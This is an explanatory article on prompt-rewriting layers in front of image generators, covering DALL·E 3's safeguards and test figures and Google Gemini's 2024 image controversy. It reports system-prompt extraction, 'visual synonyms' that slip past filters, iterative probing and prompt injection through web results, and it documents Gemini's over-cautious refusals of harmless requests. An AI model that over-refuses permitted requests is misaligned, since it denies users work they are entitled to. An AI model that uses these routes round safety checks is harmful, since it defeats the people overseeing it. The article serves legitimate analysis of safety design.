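# Prompt-rewriting models as a safety layer in front of generators

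## How a rewriting layer works and what it is for

A prompt-rewriting layer is a language model (the rewriter) that sits between a person and the model that produces the final image, video or text (the generator). The rewriter writes its own version of the person's request, and only that version reaches the generator. Providers rewrite requests to get better pictures from short descriptions and to keep out content that their rules forbid, two largely unrelated aims. The best-known example is DALL·E 3, which OpenAI connected to ChatGPT in 2023. The practice has outlived that model, and OpenAI still tells developers, in documentation current in late 2026, that its chat model will automatically revise their image prompts "for improved performance".

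### From request to picture

OpenAI and Microsoft call the rewriting step in DALL·E 3 "prompt transformation". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a documentation page for the DALL·E 3 service that the company ran on its Azure cloud until March 2026, gives a harmless example. A developer sends the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", and the rewriter returns an 86-word version that adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, Puget Sound and snow on Mount Rainier. The developer didn't ask for these details, but most people would probably accept them.

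The text then goes to a filter, which allows or blocks the request without changing it. If the filter blocks the request, the developer receives the category and severity of the problem. Otherwise the generator makes the image, and an output check, a classifier or model that inspects the finished image, allows or blocks it. The developer also receives the rewritten text in a field named "revised_prompt" and can compare it with the original.

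Providers put the filter in different places. An older version of Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* page describes filtering after rewriting and before generation, so the filter checks the text that the generator will receive. In ChatGPT, OpenAI ran classifiers on the messages between the user and the chatbot, which include the user's original request. Because rewriting changes the text, a request that passes a filter before rewriting may not pass one afterward, and vice versa.

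An image generator first uses a text encoder to convert the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that capture how its words relate to one another. In a diffusion model such as DALL·E 3, the picture starts as random noise. A neural network trained on a huge collection of captioned images estimates which part of the picture is noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this many times, while the embeddings guide each step towards images that fit the prompt. Autoregressive generators, such as the one in ChatGPT that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes, build the image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text and the pieces already made. Both types fill in whatever the prompt leaves open based on what was common in their training images. Rewriting works because longer prompts leave less open.

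Some notation will help. Write *p* for the user's request, *R* for the rewriter and *G* for the generator. The image is then *G*(*R*(*p*)); without a rewriter it would be *G*(*p*). Chance enters at both steps. Microsoft warns that its rewriter can turn one prompt into many variants, and a generator makes different images from the same text when the starting noise differs. For that reason Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, describe a generator's behaviour on a prompt as a probability distribution over images. A safety figure for such a system has to be a rate, and the rate that matters most to the public is the residual unsafe rate: the share of requests that end with a violating image in front of the user after all layers have acted. It has two factors:

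residual unsafe rate = P(a violating image is made) × P(the checks miss it, given that it violates)

The checks' recall is the share of violating images they catch, so the probability of a miss is one minus recall. A rewriter mainly affects the chance that the generator produces a violating image, while filters and output checks affect the chance of missing one.

The two factors are not independent, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce violating images, then counted how many of those images the prompt check or the image check would have caught. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images violated policy (22.0%), and both checks missed 27 of those (3.9%), leaving a residual rate of about 0.87% of all images. In thinking mode, where the model reasons and can use tools before it draws, only 6.7% of images violated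 policy, but the checks missed 12.5% of them. The residual rate was therefore almost the same, about 0.84%, even though the share of violating images had fallen by more than two-thirds. OpenAI credits that fall to safe completion, which trains a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright. The most likely reason the residual rate barely changed is that safe completion removed the blatant cases, which the checks would have caught anyway, though the counts of missed images (27 and 58) are small.

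### Several jobs for one rewriter

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT had to make prompts work better, remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically, and give people specific attributes where a request left them open. OpenAI calls this last step grounding. Microsoft's version also had instructions to steer away from sexual, hateful and violent content and from self-harm. Microsoft describes the instructions as one "safety and quality system message". A single rewriter may therefore add detail for quality, remove names, brands and disallowed content, and vary the people a request leaves unspecified, all in one pass.

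A rewriter that removes content from a prompt acts as a sanitizer, a program that changes an input to make it safe to pass on. A filter can err only by letting through something bad or blocking something good. A sanitizer can make both mistakes, and because it produces new text, it can also produce something nobody asked for. It may remove an objectionable phrase but leave the rest of the idea, or spoil a request that needed no changes. A check that runs before the sanitizer also does not cover the new text that the generator receives.

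Even when a rewriter only adds detail, it makes decisions for the user. The example prompt in OpenAI's current documentation asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal is wearing the scarf. The rewriter puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. A user who had pictured the cat in the scarf gets a different image from the one they intended.

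The rewriter's jobs start to conflict when the prompt includes people. Suppose someone asks for a poster of the four Marlowe sisters opening their bakery in 1962, the eldest cutting the ribbon with a bread knife, under a Coca-Cola sign. The rewriter cannot be sure that the Marlowes are not famous, so it drops the name and writes "four women". The women now have no stated background, so the instruction to vary unspecified people applies to them. Each gets a different ancestry, and the family resemblance is lost. The sign becomes a generic soda advertisement, which removes some of the period detail that the quality instructions call for. A cautious rewriter swaps the knife for scissors. To enrich the scene, it adds a crowd on the pavement, which means a dozen more people to vary. Each edit is defensible, but the poster no longer shows the four sisters the customer wanted. If the rewriter had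 kept the word "sisters", the variation step might have left them alone, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs and orders its instructions.

Rewriting can reduce intent preservation, the extent to which the rewritten request still asks for what the user wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that automatic transformations may alter a prompt's meaning, carry biases of their own and clash with individual preferences. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured the loss in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it, randomly assigning each person to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with most rewriting suppressed, or DALL·E 3 with its normal rewriting. Participants did not know that a model might change their words. People using DALL·E 3 came closer to the target than people using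 DALL·E 2, but rewriting eliminated 58% of that gain. Copying a fixed target is about the worst case for a rewriter, because every added detail is likely to be wrong. Someone with only a vague idea of what they wanted might well have preferred the embellished version. The targets were also ordinary commercial and architectural pictures, so the experiment measures how rewriting affects harmless requests, not how much it improves safety.

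### Refusing, filtering or changing the generator instead

A provider who wants fewer violating images has other options, and all of them change what the system produces. Lee and colleagues prove an elementary bound that makes this exact. Let *u*₀ be the chance that the unaltered generator makes a violating image from a given request, and *u* the chance once some safety measure is in place. Let TV, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of images. The violating images are one such set, so

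*u* ≥ *u*₀ − TV

If a request yields a violating image 40% of the time and the provider will tolerate 5%, at least 35 percentage points of probability have to move from violating images to acceptable ones. Requests already below 5% need no change, so an ideal safety measure would alter the results of risky requests only. The available measures all fall short of this in different ways.

Refusal, where the chat model declines in words, leaves the user with no picture. Its typical error is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the provider's own rules allow. OpenAI (2025) tested this on conversations that red teamers (hired adversarial testers) had written for GPT-4o's image generator. Blocking at the prompt and output stages avoided unsafe results 95.5% of the time and over-refusal 94.1% of the time. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the first figure by 1.6 points, to 97.1%,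 and lowered the second by 8.5 points, to 85.6%. The test prompts were far more provocative than ordinary ones.

Filters make the same kind of error, often because of a single alarming word. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 4,600 harmless requests that look risky, including one for a Minecraft tutorial involving fireworks, which DALL·E 3 refused. Across the services tested, those that did better on harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the system around the generator. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless requests about individual privacy through its developer interface and 88% inside ChatGPT. These rates are well above what an ordinary user would meet, because the dataset kept only requests that another model tended to refuse. Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the requests,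 which reduced over-refusal but often changed their meaning.

A user who is refused or blocked learns that a rule prevented the request. An honest user can then rephrase it or go elsewhere. Someone probing the system learns the same thing, and *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) counts this feedback as a weakness of all-or-nothing blocking. It proposes sanitizing only the offending region of an image instead.

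With rewriting, the user always gets a picture but may never find out that it answers a different request. *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, an article in The Decoder, called this "essentially a stealth moderation system." Developers can see the change in the "revised_prompt" field, but people using an app built on the same service can see it only if the developer passes it on. A rewriter that works from text alone also has no information about the resulting image. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* that such rewriters let some unsafe images through and change prompts that were already safe.

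The remaining option is to alter the generator, by filtering its training data or editing its weights so that it can no longer depict a concept well. This is the only protection that still works when a company publishes its model, because, as *OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes, anyone with the code and weights can remove the surrounding checks. This matters less for a hosted service, whose users have no access to the weights. Altering the generator also damages harmless pictures. *Disciplined Diffusion* gives the example of skin texture, which a generator uses for both pornography and portraits, so suppressing one damages the other. The change applies to every request, and Lee and colleagues add that a new policy may require retraining. Users also get no explanation when the weakened generator draws something badly. *InGuard* (2026) instead runs checks inside the generation process and leaves the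 base model's weights unchanged. In tests on five open-weight generators, it matched or beat an external guardrail on safety and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less.

Direct comparisons between rewriting and blocking in commercial products are rare and hard to interpret. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of several companies' models, gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on a set of harmful requests, against 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It describes Nano Banana Pro as softening requests, whereas Seedream 4.5 blocks them or lets them through. But the two products have different generators, training data and rules, so the 12-point gap cannot be attributed to rewriting.

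### Three sources of trouble

A violating or unwanted image can result from a harmless request. Early versions of DALL·E 3, for example, sometimes made suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, from requests that had no such intent. Such an image can also result from a user deliberately wording a request to get disallowed content, or from third-party text, such as a web page the system consults while preparing the image. These cases involve different people with different aims, so test results for one are a poor guide to the others.

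Harmless requests involve no adversary and rarely produce failures, but their volume is enormous. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts OpenAI's output at 4 billion images a week, so one failure in a million would still mean 4,000 images weekly. Estimating a rate that low takes a very large sample of real traffic, and the prompts that companies write to provoke violations are no substitute. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports residual unsafe rates of 1.09% and 1.41% for two models on such prompts, but warns that these figures do not represent how often such prompts arise in production, so multiplying them by 4 billion would not give a meaningful estimate of weekly failures.

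A rewriter may behave perfectly on a million ordinary requests and still fail against someone who keeps revising a prompt after seeing the result. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, fifty attempts would give about a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a person learns from the ones that fail, which a fixed list of test prompts doesn't reproduce. Cheng and colleagues left deliberately deceptive prompts out of their benchmark, so a service's score on it doesn't measure how the service handles this kind of user.

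ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live web search results when making an image, and version 2.5 lets people use shared prompts, so text the user did not write can reach the model that composes the final prompt. If that model follows instructions in this text, the result is prompt injection, and the victim is an honest user. The image may break no content rule. For example, a stranger's web address on a birthday invitation would pass every check for violence or nudity. The residual unsafe rate does not count such an image, whichever set of requests a company uses to measure it. To measure prompt injection, a tester has to plant instructions in the third-party text and count how often the model follows them when it writes the final prompt.

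## DALL·E 3, 2023: ChatGPT writes the prompt

OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in autumn 2023 and published a system card, a report on a product's risks and safeguards, on 3 October. OpenAI removed the model from its developer interface on 12 May 2026, as Notebookcheck reported and OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* had announced. The company then set 30 August 2026 as the closing date for the DALL-E GPT, the custom version of ChatGPT for making images, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. DALL·E 3 is still worth studying because its rewriting layer is unusually well documented. OpenAI published test results, users published what appear to be the rewriter's instructions, and anyone could compare a request with its rewritten version.

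### A generator trained on long captions

People who caption pictures on the web usually name the main subject and leave out details such as the sink in the kitchen or the words on a sign. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the technical paper on DALL·E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed poor captions for the way image generators ignored parts of a prompt. They trained a captioning model to write long descriptions that covered the background, the style and any visible text, and ran it over the whole training set. DALL·E 3 was trained on a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones.

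A generator works best with prompts that resemble its training text, and a typical user's six-word prompt no longer did. Betker and colleagues therefore had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, expand short prompts into descriptions of 15 to 80 words. They tested the effect on Drawbench, a collection of deliberately awkward prompts, and used a vision model to score the images. DALL·E 3 drew 70.4% of the pictures correctly from the short prompts and 81.0% from the expanded ones. The older DALL·E 2 gained only 3.4 points from the same expansion. DALL·E 3 thus needed a rewriter for reasons unrelated to safety, and OpenAI could add its content rules to the instructions that ChatGPT already required.

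Drawbench and the experiment by Jahani and colleagues penalize different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the experiment, rewriting wiped out more than half of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. Participants were trying to copy a fixed picture, so invented details counted against them. The Drawbench judge compared each picture with the original short prompt and was told to ignore objects that the prompt didn't mention, so invented details did not lower the score. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning. Rewriting seems to have made pictures more likely to contain both what the user asked for and things the user had not asked for.

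Few casual users would have minded ChatGPT rewriting their prompts. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked for a posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco Formula 1 race. ChatGPT wrote four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and put yachts in three of them. Willison could click on a picture to see its prompt, then ask for changes in ordinary language, and ChatGPT would revise the prompts.

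### Five safeguards

OpenAI listed five mitigations in the system around the generator:

- ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt for a sensitive request.
- Input classifiers checked the messages between the user and ChatGPT, and a violation led to a refusal.
- Blocklists stopped particular terms. OpenAI compiled them from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users.
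- Prompt transformation rewrote the request.
- Output classifiers inspected the finished picture and could withhold it.

OpenAI also filtered the most explicit pictures out of the training data, but it loosened the broad filters it had used for DALL·E 2 and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual imagery. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the generator against drawing them. Loosening the filters reduced that bias, but presumably also made the generator better at drawing suggestive pictures, so OpenAI had to rely more on the other safeguards.

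To label the training pictures for its "racy" content output classifier, OpenAI first ran a text filter on the prompts behind them, but unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures. A classifier trained on those labels caught one of 64 violating pictures in a test set, many of which had only a small offensive area. OpenAI then relabelled the data with a tool that analyses the pictures themselves, and added artificial examples in which an offensive patch covers a fifth of an otherwise ordinary image. With these and a few other changes, the classifier caught 50 of the 64. A rewriter that works from text alone has the same limitation as the first classifier, because a prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict what the picture will show.

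That handicap is greatest when a harmless request produces a suggestive picture, because the text contains nothing to remove. OpenAI handled these cases in the generator. When the output classifier flagged a picture, the system resubmitted the same prompt with a special setting that made the classifier steer the denoising process away from racy results. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive pictures, the rate of such pictures had fallen to 0.7% by launch.

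### The published instructions

By late October 2023, users had extracted a long block of instructions that appeared to tell ChatGPT how to write prompts for DALL·E 3. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed the text and noted that different accounts got the same text, which suggests that the model had not made it up. OpenAI had not officially confirmed that it was genuine. Willison obtained the text independently and also thought it was genuine, because language models are very good at repeating text they have been given and he knew of no leaked prompt that had turned out to be wrong.

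Some of the rules concerned quality. ChatGPT had to translate prompts in other languages into English, state the type of image at the start, and write a detailed paragraph of more than three sentences for each picture. It could name an artist whose last work was more than 100 years old, such as Van Gogh, but had to replace the name of a more recent artist, such as Picasso or Kahlo, with three adjectives describing the style, plus an artistic movement or era and the artist's main medium.

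The longest rules concerned people. ChatGPT had to specify the descent and gender of each person in a picture without changing the number of people the user had asked for. It could use "diverse" only for groups of more than three, and it could not give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. It was also not allowed to alter memes or the origins of fictional characters. When a request named or hinted at a real person, ChatGPT had to "silently" substitute a generic description that revealed only the person's gender and physique. This applied even if the user asked it not to change the prompt or it did not recognize the name. A name could stay if it would appear only as text in the picture.

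Some of the rules conflicted. One prohibited images of politicians and other public figures and required ChatGPT to suggest something else. Another required it to remove the name and draw the picture anyway. Both applied to a request for a named president, so the user might get a refusal or a picture of an anonymous politician, depending on which rule the model followed. ChatGPT was also supposed to summarize its prompts for the user in plain text but never to refer to them before or after making the images. Willison concluded from the level of detail that the rules had grown over months of testing, which would also explain the conflicts.

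OpenAI's public description, *About DALL·E 3*, was simpler. It tells users that the system declines requests for a public figure by name and for the style of a living artist, but doesn't mention that ChatGPT might replace the name and carry on. Developers got a more direct explanation. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one participant quoted documentation stating that OpenAI rewrote prompts "for safety reasons, and to add more detail". *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) studied the service from outside and likewise concluded that its rewriting stage served both to improve images and to filter harmful content.

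### Testing the rules on public figures

Of its content rules, OpenAI published the most detailed data on the one covering public figures. In a trial of an early version with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found public figures in about 3,500 images, or less than 2.6%. It responded by adding ChatGPT refusals, extending the blocklist, rewriting requests for public figures, and using a classifier to detect them in finished images.

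In one of two tests, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for public figures. A classifier looked for faces in the resulting images, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images identified them, and people reviewed the labels. The early version of DALL·E 3 produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images and the launch version in none. That is a good result, but a system that fails 0.6% of the time would still produce no failures in 500 images about one time in twenty.

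The other test used 500 prompts from the early trial that OpenAI had found likely to produce public figures. These were closer to real use and often less explicit. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without public figures. (0.7% of 500 is 3.5, so OpenAI either rounded or counted images instead of prompts.)

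The 0.7% is a residual unsafe rate, a share of all requests. But almost two-thirds of the requests produced no picture at all. Among those that did, the rate was

0.7 / (100 − 33.8 − 29.0) = 0.7 / 37.2 ≈ 1.9%

Neither figure measures the rewriter's contribution alone. OpenAI changed several safeguards between the early version and launch, so the fall from 2.5% to zero could be due to any of them. The examples in the card also suggest that the early version replaced names in prompts, so the 2.5% figure would already reflect some rewriting.

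The second test also doesn't show how often rewriting failed. ChatGPT let 331 of the 500 requests through, and the image component stopped 145 of these. Rewriting could have failed on anywhere from about 1% of the 331 requests, if the 145 were all false alarms or blocklist matches, to about 45%, if all 145 produced a recognizable public figure that the output classifier then caught. Even the successes may not be due to rewriting, because the generator might not have drawn a good likeness from the original wording. To measure the rewriter's effect, OpenAI would have had to run the same prompts with rewriting on and off while leaving the other safeguards unchanged, and the card contains no such comparison for public figures.

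### What remains when the name is gone

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so it can associate a face or a landmark with a description as well as a name. A prompt for an iron lattice tower on four curved legs beside the Seine will probably produce the Eiffel Tower. OpenAI uses the term "visual synonyms" for harmless words that can produce content it wants to keep out. Its system card describes them as a particular weakness of input classifiers and a reason to have several layers of protection. OpenAI's testers found that the model could also draw well-known people from suggestive keywords, without a name. The early version might even draw a real pop star when the prompt asked only for a famous one.

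A rewriter has to remove a person's identity and keep the rest of the request, but the rest may be enough to identify the person. In one of the card's examples, a user asks for a basketball star as a jockey at the Kentucky Derby. The rewriter replaces the name with "a professional basketball player" and keeps everything else. In another, it replaces a statesman's name with "a well-respected elderly black politician", which still gives his profession, age, race and reputation. If one such man dominates the training pictures that fit this description, the generator may well draw him. OpenAI presented these as cases in which the early version sometimes produced public figures without an explicit request.

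The published instructions have ChatGPT write "politician" instead of "president" and "religious figure" instead of "Pope", because a title can identify someone as surely as a name. Writing "a person" would identify nobody, but the user would lose most of what they asked for. ChatGPT can remove only the clues it recognizes, and the generator, a different model with different training data, may associate a face with words that ChatGPT treats as generic.

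The closest thing to an isolated test of these instructions concerns copyrighted characters. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave the extracted instructions to GPT-4 and had it rewrite requests for 50 popular characters. They sent the rewritten prompts to Playground v2.5, an open generator, with no filter or output check. The generator produced about 30 recognizable characters without rewriting and about 14 with it. The rewrites that failed tended to contain more words closely associated with the character. The images also matched the general traits of the request slightly better after rewriting, probably because the prompts were more detailed.

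Halving the number is a substantial effect for one layer, but far from enough on its own. He and colleagues reduced the count to about four by combining rewriting with a negative prompt, which lists things for the generator to avoid. To write that list, the system must first work out which character the user has in mind. These counts are approximate because they were judged by a vision model with 82.5% accuracy. DALL·E 3 might also have responded differently to the same rewritten prompts.

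### Choosing a configuration

The rewriter also had to specify people's ethnicity or gender when a request left them open. In the early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions for writing prompts. It also tried having a second language model rewrite ChatGPT's prompt, using either GPT-4 or a version of the smaller GPT-3.5 trained for the task.

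| Second rewriting model | Score with untuned instructions | Score with tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (launch version) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with tuned instructions and no second model. Tuning had raised the score by 3.2 points, and a second model would have added another 11 to 13. Even with untuned instructions, a second model did better than the launch version. OpenAI cited trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. Another model call means a longer wait for every picture, including the great majority that raise no concern. With tuned instructions, the smaller model beat GPT-4, but it would still have added delay and complexity.

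These scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal rewriting behaviour, and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. The table is in the card's discussion of bias, and the tests check whether ChatGPT adds gender and race to the prompts that need them and how varied its choices are. A score of 64.0 does not mean that 36% of pictures were biased, let alone unsafe. The scores also do not measure whether a second model would have stopped more sexual or violent images.

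### Over-grounding

Describing one person in a prompt can also change how the generator draws other people and the setting. In OpenAI's example, a woman plays the violin beside a guitarist at an intimate concert. Calling the guitarist Asian made the generator draw the violinist as Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her background. Calling the guitarist African did not have this effect. In another pair of images, an elderly gentleman reads a newspaper in a park. Adding the word "Japanese" changed both his appearance and the blurred scenery behind him. A rewriter that adds one word to vary a person may therefore also change where the scene appears to take place.

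OpenAI used the term "over-grounding" for unnecessary additions to a prompt, which it saw especially in early versions. Sometimes the rewriter added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. One example in the card is a picture of tiny potato kings ruling over a kingdom of potato farms. In the over-grounded version, a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles stand among the potato citizens. The rewriter had apparently applied a rule about people to a request that contained no people. The published instructions include the line "Adjust only human descriptions", which may be a response to cases like this one.

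Some users saw what looked like traces of the added words in their pictures. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* collected images from autumn 2023 with the phrase "ethnically ambiguous", or a garbled version of it, written in them. One user had asked for a meme with Homer Simpson. The most likely explanation is that the rewriter added the phrase as a description and the generator drew it as text, but nobody confirmed this.

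The same rewriter often left out attributes that its published instructions called for. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt specified "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", the rewriter typically added nothing about diversity, and the images generally showed little. When they asked for "a successful person" 20 times, every image showed what appeared to be a young white man. None of those rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, but a typical one added a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office with a skyline view. Under the rules published the previous October, ChatGPT should have specified descent and gender in every case. Either OpenAI had changed the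 rules by then or the model did not follow them consistently.

A rewriter can also introduce stereotypes, as OpenAI had warned in the card. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 for people from 206 countries and territories in five everyday situations, such as jogging or cooking at home. The 206 leave out South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because OpenAI's service blocked these harmless requests for them. The rewriter added the word "traditional" to 88% of the cooking prompts and 32% of the prompts about drinking coffee, but to only 1% of those about working on a laptop. Across all five situations, the word appeared in 50.3% of the prompts that produced images showing traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others.

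This doesn't prove that the word "traditional" caused the clothes. In a cooking prompt, it may describe the meal or the kitchen, and a generator may associate cooking with traditional dress whatever the prompt contains. Images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview also showed traditional dress, in 25.7% of cases against 31.1% for DALL·E 3, so OpenAI's rewriter can't be the whole explanation. In one case, though, the connection is clear. Alsudais asked for people playing soccer in a public park, and the rewriter specified that they be dressed for the sport "while also reflecting their cultural context". The picture showed them in traditional clothes that were impractical for soccer.

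## Gemini's inaccurate pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot at the start of February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Much like ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, Gemini took the user's request and sent a prompt to a separate generator, Imagen 2. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people, because it had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms and women of colour as nineteenth-century US senators.

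### From launch to pause

The first complaints were about pictures of present-day people. Robertson's article in The Verge, *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, traced them to a former Google employee who had asked for pictures of a Swedish woman and an American woman and got mostly or only people of colour. Other users, many of them on the political right, then asked for pictures of historical figures. One asked for a "historically accurate depiction" of a medieval British king and got a female ruler and men of several races.

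The news agency AP could not verify which prompts had produced the most widely shared images, but reporters soon got similar results. One of Robertson's colleagues asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson's own request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man. (The first woman to serve in the Senate, who was white, did so in 1922.) But Robertson got almost exclusively white men for "the Founding Fathers", while Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports getting people of colour for much the same request. Chance or changes that Google made during the week could explain the difference.

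Google apologized on 21 February and announced the pause the next day, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly" and that Google hoped to restore it within a few weeks, according to Quartz. Six months later, in August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that paying subscribers would be able to make pictures of people again, starting in English and with a newer generator, Imagen 3. The company said it had improved its evaluation sets and done more red-teaming. Free users had to wait until early 2025, when Li found the feature working on some accounts, as described in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

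### Google's explanation

On 23 February, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan named two causes of the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, wrongly treating them as sensitive.

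The second fault, over-caution, affected people who tried to work around the first. Gemini refused when Engadget's reporter asked it to make its pictures of popes historically accurate. It would make a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one, even though Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. The over-caution also went beyond race. AP found that Gemini declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square.

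AP called Raghavan's account a "partial explanation", which is fair because he didn't say what the tuning consisted of or how a three-week-old feature had grown more cautious "over time". In a talk reported by Fortune (2024), Google co-founder Sergey Brin more bluntly blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing". That is plausible, because testers could have found the problem with obvious prompts, such as requests for pictures of popes or founding fathers.

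### The dispute over hidden additions

Many journalists were more specific than Google about the cause, saying that Gemini was adding words such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to people's requests without telling them. Raghavan's post does not mention this, and the "tuning" it describes could mean training the generator further, giving the chatbot instructions, or training a separate rewriter. Only the last two would necessarily involve changing the prompt.

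About two weeks before the pause, and before the scandal began, the AI specialist Peter Gostev wrote on LinkedIn that Gemini added ethnicities when it modified a prompt, as McKay recounts in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Gostev had got Gemini to display what seemed to be its instructions. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) cited a similar description that a user on X had obtained from the chatbot. It also noted that OpenAI had introduced much the same technique for DALL·E 2 in July 2022. However, a chatbot can invent a description of its own workings, and OpenAI's use of the technique doesn't prove that Google used it.

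A small experiment provides better evidence about where the fault lay. *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024) reports that prompts about medieval England produced historically plausible people in ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2. If both products used the same generator, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But one reporter tried only a few prompts, and Google could have tuned the generator differently for Gemini. Gemini also introduced Robertson's senators as "diverse US senators from the 1800s", although the request had not included the word "diverse", so the chatbot had at least added the word to its own description of the task.

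Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most detailed account. It was published by Pirate Wires, an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Unnamed people close to the project told Solana that Gemini passed image requests to a smaller language model used only to rewrite them. Google had trained this model on examples written by another language model, which was given pages of instructions about diversity. A request for an auto mechanic would become several prompts, each for a mechanic of a different ancestry. Solana's sources also said that colleagues had warned the team about the problem before launch. If the sources described the design correctly, it resembled the second rewriting model that OpenAI had tested for DALL·E 3 and left out of the launch version.

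Google confirmed none of this in its public statements that month. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, came closest when he wrote that Google designed image generation to reflect its users around the world and would "continue to do this for open ended prompts", which confirms the aim but not the method. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated as fact that Gemini rewrote prompts and advertised a podcast interview with Hassabis about why, but the wording was Platformer's own. Hidden rewriting is still the most likely explanation, given the separate generator, the ImageFX result and the agreement between several independent accounts.

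### Open requests and settled ones

OpenAI said its 2022 technique applies when a prompt describes a person but "does not specify race or gender", and gave "firefighter" as an example. "A medieval British king" doesn't specify race either, so a rule that looks only for missing words would treat the two prompts alike, even though a reader can infer the king's likely race from the period and place.

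The mix of ancestries that makes sense in a picture depends on the whole request. Pictures of a German soldier in 1943 should nearly always show someone from one group. Pictures of a doctor could show people from many groups, and no historical fact determines the right mix, so the provider has to choose one. Many requests lie in between. Baum and Villasenor, who documented how unevenly DALL·E 3 added diversity in 2024, give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should reflect the people usually found in those cities. Both scenes might include a few foreigners, but the overall mix should differ. A single rule that spreads people evenly across groups will be about right for some requests and badly wrong for others.

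Even when a range of people is appropriate, the fault is hard to judge from a small set of pictures. If 60% of the women in a country are white and a system draws four of them at random, it will show no white women about 3% of the time (0.4 to the fourth power). One such set therefore proves little, but several in a row would suggest a rule rather than chance.

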